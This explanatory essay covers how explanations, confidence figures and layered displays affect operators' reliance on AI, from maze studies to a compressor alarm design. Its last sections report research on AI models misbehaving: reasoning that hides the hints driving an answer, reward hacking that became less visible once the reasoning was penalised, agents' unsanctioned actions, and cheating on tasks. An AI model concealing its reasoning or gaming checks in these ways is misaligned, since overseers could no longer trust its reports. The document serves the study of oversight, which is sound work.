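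The highlighted path measurably reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not in small or medium ones. Checking a marked path for crossed walls is much quicker than solving a maze that large. When the researchers gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), which took more work to check, people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did without an explanation.

In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may not be zero. This version also sets an unrealistic standard, because a system that can detect its own illegal move has no reason to suggest that exit.

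People also accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent. If the AI is wrong in one maze out of five, perfect checking adds at most an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. Most of the experiments paid about 20 cents a minute, so those gains equal the pay for half a minute of work and less than a second of work, respectively.

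The same reasoning applies to an operator. On average, a check is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that the check reveals this, L the loss from acting on a wrong output, and c the cost of the check. Suppose a needless shutdown costs $20,000, and a technician's visit costs $50 and always reveals a false alarm. If nine in ten alarms are false, a visit saves $18,000 on average. If one in 10,000 is false, it saves only $2. An operator with a very reliable system thus has good reason to stop checking, unless the possible loss is enormous or the check costs almost nothing. An explanation can help by lowering c or raising d.

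Vasconcelos and colleagues' result is the best evidence that explanations of logic can help people catch errors, but few real explanations are as easy to check as a path through a maze. Anyone who follows the path without meeting a wall knows that the exit is right. SHAP values can't be checked this way, because an operator who reads that temperature contributed 0.24 to the fault score usually doesn't know what a correct contribution would be. It would be more useful to tell her that the alarm came from a vibration peak at the frequency a damaged bearing produces, because a technician can look for the same peak with a handheld meter.

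Checkability also helps explain the other results. The bathroom formula contained everything people needed to find the mistake, but they first had to notice that the apartment was unusual. Clinicians had to guess what the highlighted area of a heat map meant. The highlighted words in the reviews could all be genuine evidence for the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong, so checking them didn't show whether the answer was right. This interpretation fits the experiments well, but it comes largely from comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

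### What happened when people saw reliability

Operators can't tell which outputs to doubt from a system's overall reliability alone. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter studied pilots using a neural network that helps them detect and handle ice on their aircraft. In a simulator, one group of instructor pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while another had a display of its current confidence and how that had changed over time. The pilots with the display matched their trust more closely to what the system could do and had fewer stalls caused by ice.

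A drop in the system's confidence during an icing encounter gives pilots a reason to reconsider while they can still change course. The experiment also measured the number of stalls, a practical outcome, which makes it stronger evidence than a trust questionnaire. But the system's confidence helps in this way only if it is lower when the system is wrong.

Operators may also benefit from knowing why a system makes mistakes. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. With that information they trusted and used the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

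The explanation in those studies therefore corrected underreliance but risked causing overreliance. A general reason for errors can make each mistake seem excusable without helping anyone predict the next one. Telling operators about a specific weakness, such as the compressor model's high scores after a start, is more useful because they then know which outputs to discount. A 2025 experiment by Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human-AI performance in a dynamic control task*, supports this approach.

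The choice of figure also matters. In Du, Huang and Yang (2020), people who were given a decision aid's hit rate and correct-rejection rate used the aid less appropriately and scored lower than those given its predictive values or its overall likelihood of being right. This is consistent with the arithmetic of alarms. For the compressor, the predictive value of 9% is more useful than the overall figure of 98%, which mostly reflects days without an alarm.

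### Confidence compared with explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, compared confidence information and explanations in the same task. Participants recruited online used eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made their own prediction, saw the AI's, and chose between them. The first experiment had 72 participants, half of whom also saw the AI's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10".

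People who saw the AI's confidence adopted its prediction more often when the confidence was above 80%. Those who did not see it adopted predictions at about the same rate at every confidence level. In a second experiment, nine people instead saw bars showing the Shapley value of each fact. The bars did not change how often they adopted the AI's prediction at any confidence level. Nine people are too few to show that explanations have no effect, but the difference from showing confidence was statistically significant.

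Despite this better-matched trust, people who saw the AI's confidence did not make more accurate final decisions. Alone, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, because the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases. People also found the cases hard where the AI was unsure, and were still slightly less accurate than it was, so they could tell when to doubt its prediction but had no better one to replace it with.

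The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second AI without the person's marital status and telling those participants that the AI lacked it. This made no significant difference. Leaving out marital status lowered the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83% on ordinary test cases, so the extra knowledge was of little use.

### What the person knows that the system does not

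Information about a system's reliability, like the handover of doubtful cases, is most useful to operators who have evidence of their own, such as a second sensor or a technician at the machine.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of the evidence, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI to people alone and to AI alone, and measured the differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

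When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination outperformed either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion.

In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, some participants learned how accurate the AI was on the type of case in front of them. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time and the AI again 73%, while together they reached 69%.

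Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference across the 106 experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to them. That recommendation seems too strong, because an average over many tasks can hide explanations that helped in some and harmed in others, as in the small and large mazes. The analysis also compares experiments that differ in many other respects. The results are good evidence that adding an explanation to a typical AI system does not reliably help, but they don't show that a well-chosen explanation can't.

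Newer work raises doubts about always showing people an AI's predictions. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people did not respond enough when the AI was confident, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. Distrust of the AI mattered less. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the rest to people, along with its prediction. In a 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that showing people the predictions adds a negligible benefit over this division of work.

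This finding usefully corrects the focus on overreliance, because an operator who overrules a confident and correct system also does harm. But it supports automation only where the AI's confidence is justified. Mislabeling a news story is also easier to correct than wrongly stopping a compressor, and fact-checkers don't have to take over within seconds when the system fails.

### How closely the experiments resemble real work

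Most participants in these experiments were not professionals, and the tasks were short. Bansal and colleagues' review tasks took 13 minutes on average. An operator may work with the same system for years, know the machine well, and face serious consequences for a mistake. She may also have other work to do when an alarm sounds. These differences could make explanations more or less useful, so we can't assume the results for online workers apply to operators.

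Experiments also contain far more errors than many real systems make. The AI was wrong in 20% of the mazes, 16% of the reviews and 35% of the law school questions. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a test of 30 cases has a 97% chance of containing no errors. Short experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an explanation would alert someone to the first failure in a year. By contrast, most of the compressor operator's alarms are false, and her main risk is dismissing a real one.

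Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified human decision experiments considered harmful* that many experiments don't give participants the information that even a perfectly rational person would need to identify the right answer. A participant who accepts a wrong output in such an experiment has not necessarily reasoned badly. This objection doesn't apply to the mazes, where anyone with enough time could find the correct exit.

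Participants in most studies also never learn whether they were right. In Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, researchers went back to the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical study had 30 cases in one session, no practice and no feedback. Only ten gave feedback on outcomes in any of their conditions. The reanalysis measured how people with AI did relative to the better of the two alone:

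| | Results | Difference from the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues therefore think explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, since an operator could learn over time that alarms attributed mostly to temperature are usually false. But no study in the set randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the pattern may have other causes. The positive estimate also comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero.

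In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants received feedback after every case. Those who saw explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, but those who saw only the AI's confidence did just as well. Comparing explanations only with people or the AI alone would therefore overstate their benefit. Explanations can also help without feedback, since the maze paths reduced overreliance even though participants received none during the main test.

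A technician who checks the compressor after an alarm soon finds out whether the alarm was real, but nobody inspects the compressor when the model raises no alarm. Operators would therefore learn about false alarms much faster than about missed faults. The plant could compensate in training by replaying old cases with known outcomes, including faults that the model missed.

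## How much should an operator be shown, and when?

A faithful explanation is useless if the operator has no time to read it. A compressor operator with half an hour to decide can look at the inputs and the test record, but one with ten seconds to override a shutdown can take in perhaps one line. Most research on how much to show operators has used military simulations in which one person supervises several unmanned vehicles.

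### Situation awareness and the transparency model

*Situation awareness* is knowing what is going on in a changing environment. Endsley's 1995 theory divides it into perceiving the basic facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A compressor operator perceives that vibration is 8 mm/s, understands that a part may be failing, and projects that the machine may fail before the shift ends.

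Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, used this theory to list what an AI system should show its supervisor. Level 1 is the system's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is the outcome it predicts, with the chance of success and the uncertainty. At level 1, a system that can slow the compressor by itself would show that vibration is high and that it plans to reduce the speed. At level 2 it would add that vibration has doubled in 40 minutes and that a full stop would cut off the gas supply. At level 3 it would add that vibration has a 70% chance of falling below 5 mm/s.

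In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, without the reasons. Like Lee and See, Chen and colleagues aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the three levels on students who commanded several kinds of vehicle. For each mission, an AI planner recommended a best plan and a second choice. Every participant completed eight missions with the basic plans, eight with the reasoning added, and eight with predictions and uncertainty as well. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the planner's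 recommendation wrong. With more detail, participants accepted more of the right recommendations and rejected more of the wrong ones. Their response time did not increase, and neither did their *workload*, the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up.

A later review of this research, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes a replication by Stowers and colleagues that showed uncertainty separately from the other predictions. Participants again did best with the most detail and reported no extra workload, but they took longer to respond. In a related study, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), performance improved when the display included uncertainty, although usability seemed to fall.

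Extra detail can also undo the benefit of an explanation. The 2018 review describes an experiment in which participants guided a robot convoy while an assistant suggested changes of route. When the assistant gave a reason, such as "dense fog ahead", they seemed less complacent and chose better routes. When it also gave the age of the report ("dense fog ahead, 1 hour"), they did about as badly as with no reason. The review suggests that the report's age was hard to interpret. Participants had no way to know whether fog reported an hour ago had cleared. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons harmed people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.

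Researchers in Australia have run a series of experiments in which the planner made mistakes of its own, such as overlooking rain on a vehicle's path. For Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles, with advice that was right 75% of the time. A basic display showed how much weight the system gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. A detailed one also showed how it had calculated each vehicle's scores. Half of the students saw nothing else:

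| | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |

These rates correspond to about 82% correct decisions with the basic display and 86% or 87% with the detailed one. The same students were right 84% of the time in practice missions without any advice, so advice with little detail did not help them. Almost all the gain from the detailed display came from students accepting correct advice more often. They caught hardly any more of the errors, although anyone could have noticed a missing rain symbol. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six such experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* and found the same pattern, along with a stronger tendency to agree with the system. Mercado's participants may have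 caught more errors because they knew things the planner had not taken into account.

The other students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the system was "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (60%). They rejected 74% of the wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident" but only 64% of that labelled "highly confident". Overall, the labels made no difference to accuracy.

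More detail may help people catch errors mainly when they expect errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants knew beforehand how reliable the advice would be. More detail helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable system but not from the more reliable one. This is mildly encouraging for the compressor, whose operators know that most alarms are false.

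### Evidence from control rooms, cockpits and ships

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, about half of them military. People who had to accept or reject proposals generally made better decisions when they saw more of the system's reasoning, and so, less clearly, did people who supervised a system and could intervene. For people who only watched, the results were unclear. Only two studies found a higher workload. Twelve of the 17 used students or other non-specialists, however, and the studies were too different to combine statistically.

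Some of the best evidence from professionals comes from nuclear operators. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments in a full-scale power plant simulator. In the first two, the screens displayed the automation's activity beside the pumps, valves and other components it controlled. Operators responded faster, noticed more deviations and found the task less complex. In the second experiment, spoken messages improved operators' situation awareness when the messages included what had failed and why, but not when they only reported what the automation was doing.

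In the third experiment, a single system started up the whole plant, and separate screens displayed its activities. The screens did not help, and operators detected fewer deviations in the plant itself. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch both the plant and the automation, and that the extra screens drew their attention away from the plant. The new system also differed from the earlier ones in other ways, so the screens may not be the only cause. Even so, an explanation about the compressor should probably appear beside the vibration reading rather than on a separate monitor.

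Studies of ship navigation suggest the same conclusion as the first two nuclear experiments. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in collision avoidance affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload.

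### Before, during and after an action

Designers can plan explanations around the time operators have to read them. One example is an assistant for air traffic controllers in Alicante, Spain, that recommends the order in which aircraft use the runway. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) divides the assistant's explanations into four layers, in line with EASA guidance on detail and timing. An overview of expected traffic takes less than 5 seconds to read. A new sequence with the main reason for the change takes less than 10 seconds, and the data behind it less than a minute. After the shift, a log of all the changes takes one to five minutes. Controllers had asked for this arrangement because at busy times they might need only the recommendation and a brief reason. So far the researchers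 have tried the design only in early sessions with simple prototypes, which don't show whether it improves decisions.

The same approach can be applied to a compressor. The operator may have seconds to override an automatic shutdown, minutes to respond to an alarm, or hours to plan a repair:

| Time to decide | In training | Before the action | During the action | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
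| Seconds | Typical wrong shutdowns, and practice in overriding them | What the system is about to do, and any failed check | The current step, and the time left to stop it | Readings, reasons and the operator's response, second by second |
| Minutes | How many alarms are real, and the model's known weaknesses | The fault, the odds and the recommended check, with reasons on request | Whether the readings are changing as expected | What the technician found |
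| Hours | How to read test records and uncertainty | Full reasoning, test record and other evidence | New readings that would change the plan | The predicted and the actual condition of the part |

The less time operators have to decide, the more they have to learn in training. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. The shorter limit made decisions less accurate and raised workload, and a more detailed display did not offset this. Students in the 2024 experiment took an average of 11 or 12 seconds to make a correct decision, so a 12-second limit would leave many of them no time to check anything.

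People also have to learn to use the detail. In the second of the 2025 experiments, the detailed display made no difference in the first 50 missions. When people used it for their last 50 missions, after practice with the other displays, their decisions were faster and more accurate than with the basic display. A plant that judges a new display after one shift may therefore reject it too early.

While the system is acting, an operator mainly needs to know whether to let it continue. If it is slowing a compressor, the display can show the predicted vibration next to the actual vibration. If the gap grows, she can see that the plan isn't working without following the reasoning behind it. Afterwards, she and her supervisor have time to review the full record. It should include what she saw at each moment, because otherwise they might judge her decision by information that appeared only later.

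### The compressor alarm in three layers

The odds on the display should come from past alarms with similar scores. Of the 54 alarms in the test record with scores above 0.9, 14 were real, or 26%. Of the other 165, only 5 were real, or 3%. At 8 mm/s and 80 °C, the three-parameter formula gives a score of 0.92, so this alarm belongs to the higher group. The display might be:

| Layer | What it shows | What the operator can decide |
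|---|---|---|
| 1. Always visible | Possible fault on compressor 3. About 1 in 4 alarms like this is real. Send a technician now. | Whether to act, and how urgently |
| 2. One click, beside the readings | Vibration 8 mm/s, up from 4 at 13:50. Temperature steady at 80 °C. At 4 mm/s there would be no alarm. Both sensors passed their checks at 14:31. | Where to look first, and whether something the model doesn't know about explains the reading |
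| 3. Separate page | 2025 test on 28 compressors at steady load, no start-ups. 14 of 54 alarms at this level were real (true share probably 16% to 39%). Same model version as in the test. | Whether "1 in 4" applies to this machine today |

The first layer shows the current state, the proposed action and the odds, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues recommend for urgent decisions. It includes an action because Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, that additional information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. The layer leaves out the score, which is not a probability, and doesn't mention a worn bearing, because the model has learned only to separate faults from normal running.

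With the second layer, the operator can use information the model doesn't have, such as that a technician has been hammering on the casing since 13:50. The third layer is mostly for the start of a shift, or for the engineer who decides whether the plant keeps using the model. If the supplier has installed a new version, the engineer should remove "1 in 4" from the first layer until there are new test results.

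Any failed check should appear in the first layer, because operators may never open the others. In the two 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants could choose the detailed display for each mission. They chose it in only 41% of missions, although there was no penalty for doing so, and about a fifth of them never chose it. They chose it more often for missions they found difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more money. Giving them the choice did not make their decisions more accurate.

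### The costs of showing more

According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, people perform best at moderate workload, and boredom and overload both lead to errors. Extra detail takes effort to read, but it can save the operator from working out what the system is doing, which may be why most experiments found no increase in workload. That may not hold in a hectic control room, so a plant should test its display on a busy shift.

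*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to alarms after many false ones. Chen and colleagues say a high false-alarm rate is the most likely reason for people to stop using automation. In a control room with 28 compressors like those in the test, about four alarms would sound each week, and a real fault would occur about every 19 days. There is about a 40% chance that ten alarms in a row would all be false. An operator who hasn't been told to expect such runs could conclude from experience that the alarms are always false.

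Grading alarms by score reduces the number of false alarms that interrupt people. Explaining each false alarm doesn't make them less frequent. If only scores above 0.9 set off a sound, the control room would hear roughly one alarm a week. The other three each week could go on a list for the daily round. Someone would still have to work through the list, because 5 of the 19 faults the model caught in the test would be on it. Tatasciore and colleagues mention studies in which people benefited from graded alarms, with an intermediate stage such as "potentially too high", but finer estimates of certainty did not help in other experiments.

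More detail can also give false reassurance, because a display that seems to explain the advice makes a separate check feel unnecessary. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could check the advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. Those with a more detailed display checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. In one study reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, airline pilots also verified proposed diversions less when the system showed more information. Checking less is reasonable if the display already contains what the check would reveal, but the second layer will repeat any wrong reading that the sensor checks miss.

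Novices and experts need different details. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that chess experts recognise patterns that beginners have to work out. An experienced technician may learn more from the raw vibration curve than from any summary of it, whereas a new operator needs to see that 3 mm/s is normal and 8 mm/s is not. The plant can easily add the normal range to the second layer for everyone and put the raw curve behind another click. The odds, the recommended action and any failed check should stay the same for both, so that two people discussing an alarm over the radio see the same first line.

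## What can the overseer of a language-model agent be told?

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text, and an *agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system or a plant's control software. The agent receives a task in words, writes some reasoning, takes an action, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it reports that the task is done. Its operator is often called an overseer because she mostly approves or stops the agent's work.

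Suppose the gas plant asks an agent to find out why compressor 3 keeps setting off the alarm. The agent might read 40 maintenance records, write a report, order a new bearing and propose running the machine at 80% speed. The report could be right and the order unnecessary, so no single verdict of correct or incorrect fits the whole job. Small error rates also compound over many steps. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right, and the agent never corrects a mistake, the chance that all are right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%.

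Unlike the compressor model, the agent gives a written account of its reasoning in plain language, which developers call the *chain of thought*. An operator can read it without training, but it is useful as an explanation of the agent's logic only if it is faithful.

### Is the written reasoning faithful?

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by solved examples in which the correct option was always (A). In other prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer. The models often followed the pattern or the suggestion and wrote plausible arguments for the answer they gave. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and only one of 426 explanations for the biased answers mentioned the bias.

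Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to do it before every answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two of them by asking each question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers counted the hint as used, with a correction for random switching, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not a sign of a more honest one.

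A technician who writes "probably the bearing" in the task description gives the agent such a hint. The agent may then name the bearing as the cause in its report and cite several maintenance records without mentioning the technician's guess. An operator who takes the report as independent confirmation of the guess is mistaken, because the guess influenced the report.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints, though less often on the available evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports tests that asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes argued for "yes" both times. The rate reached 13% for some production models but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. These rates can't be compared with the hint results, because this test detects unfaithful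 reasoning only when it leads to contradictory answers.

Which text the operator sees also matters. A reasoning model produces a long working text and then a shorter answer, and many products show only the answer or a summary. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a hint test on models whose working text can be inspected. In 55.4% of the cases where the working text acknowledged the hint, the answer did not. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint influenced the model, neither text acknowledged it.

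Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

- The text justifies an answer that the model had already settled on. Hint tests look for this.
- The model needs to write something to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers alter the written steps and check whether the answer changes as it should.
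- The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see. Researchers reword the text and check whether performance drops.

The results of the second kind of test can be hard to interpret. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into the written steps of 13 models. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, so their answers clearly depended on the steps, while larger models lost much less. The larger models may have detected the mistakes, or their answers may not have depended on the steps. The first explanation would reassure an operator, but if the second is right, an operator could learn little from the steps about how the model got its answer.

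### What happened when training penalised the reasoning

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative while trying to prevent *reward hacking*. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score in training through a shortcut that satisfies the scoring program but not the purpose of the task, such as writing code that passes only the known tests. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well.

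Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. An overseer who counted hacking-related terms in the reasoning would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

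In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A plant that buys an agent can ask whether its supplier follows the same rule. If a new version's reasoning contains fewer worrying passages than the old one's, the plant should check the agent's actions before concluding that it has improved.

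### What the reasoning is still good for

An operator can learn of a problem from the agent's written reasoning. For example, the agent may write that it couldn't open the June records and will assume they were normal, an important fact that the final report might omit. She learns much less from reasoning that mentions no problem, because there may still be one.

A second model can do much of this reading. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model watch another for reward hacking in programming tasks. The monitor caught far more when it read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs, even though it was weaker than the model it watched. OpenAI has also said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026,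 but the monitor was not running, so this is untested. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports newer research on cases where the reasoning is the main clue but looks harmless.

The reasoning also contains claims that people can check. If the agent writes that "vibration peaks at the frequency of a damaged bearing", a technician can test the machine with a handheld meter, and the result is informative whether or not the sentence describes the model's computation. Operators should therefore treat the reasoning as a list of claims to investigate.

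How much an overseer can learn from an agent's reasoning may vary from one model to the next. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that it could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. A plant that relies on reading the reasoning has to retest that practice whenever it changes models.

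### How sure does the model say it is?

A language model has two kinds of confidence. One is the probability it computes for each possible next word, which users rarely see. The other is the confidence it states when asked, such as "90% sure". The two can differ, and further training can distort either. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave an expected calibration error of 0.7% for the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions before it was trained to be a helpful assistant, and 7.4% afterwards.

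Stated confidence has usually been too high. In SimpleQA, a 2024 OpenAI test of short factual questions, models were more often right when they stated higher confidence, but their accuracy stayed below the stated figure. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Results were much worse on *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard expert questions, where GPT-4o answered about 3% correctly and had a calibration error of roughly 90 percentage points. The test exaggerates the problem because its makers kept only questions that leading models had failed, but it still shows that a model can state high confidence on questions it can't answer.

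These models are old by now, and short questions differ from long tasks. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of the newer DeepSeek v4 Pro, found a link between overconfidence and cheating on agent tasks. Across many models, those that more often made up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a software tool that doesn't exist, also cheated more often. The study treats this as weak evidence that one tendency underlies both, since both could come from a developer's priorities.

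The plant can test how well its agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If engineers check 100 diagnoses that the agent called 90% certain and find that 70 were right, operators should read "90%" as about 70% for diagnoses of that kind. The figure may not hold for work orders or computer code. Running the same task several times and comparing the answers gives another estimate of reliability, much like an ensemble, but all the runs can make the same mistake.

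### Success rates by task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's agents do the tasks its researchers give them. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

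An average of the two success rates would depend mostly on the mix of work. A team that gives its agents four monitoring tasks for every coding task would see 68% succeed, while a team with the opposite mix would see 36%. Both could truthfully report their figure as the success rate of the same agent. Even the 79% figure omits whether the failures were problems the agent missed or false alarms, which an operator needs to know.

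An agent's reliability also depends on the length of the task. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not measure only the agents' improvement. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation METR, proposed summarising an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time. This is useful for tracking progress, but an operator who has to approve a piece of work needs to know more than that the agent fails half the tasks of that length.

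A success rate should also be reported with how much help the agent had. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* cites an earlier OpenAI report in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A rate that included those tasks would mislead a plant intending to leave such an agent alone overnight.

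Bad instructions can lower an agent's success rate as much as a hard task can. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that added plausible but wrong advice to command-line tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, and warning it to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. The operator is therefore better off describing the symptoms of a problem and leaving out her theory of the cause unless she is sure of it.

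A useful record of the compressor agent's diagnoses might read: "In 2026 the agent diagnosed 40 alarms from sensor data and maintenance records, without being told a suspected cause. Engineers who inspected the machines agreed with 31 diagnoses. The agent needed help in 6 of those 31." The plant would keep separate records for work orders and for changes to machine settings.

### What system cards disclose

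A *system card* is a document, often more than a hundred pages long, in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a similar document, covers misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, the safeguards against it, the risk of losing control of the model, and tests by outsiders. The assessment of cheating and overreach is probably the most relevant part for operators, because an agent that cheats on tests may also report a repair as finished when it isn't.

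Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about written reasoning. They looked for five items:

| Item | What it would tell an operator | Disclosure by the three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the full reasoning, and facts about the model's design | Whether anyone independent can check the other four | Partial |
| Legibility | Whether people can still read the reasoning | Partial |
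| Faithfulness | Whether the reasoning reflects the computation | Partial |
| Detection | How many harmful actions a monitor misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much a monitor gains by reading the reasoning | Full |

Developers define and test these things differently, so a buyer can't compare their scores directly. Most results come from the developers' own private tests. Several developers gave METR their models' full reasoning in a pilot project, but ordinary customers usually don't get it, partly because competitors could train their own models on it.

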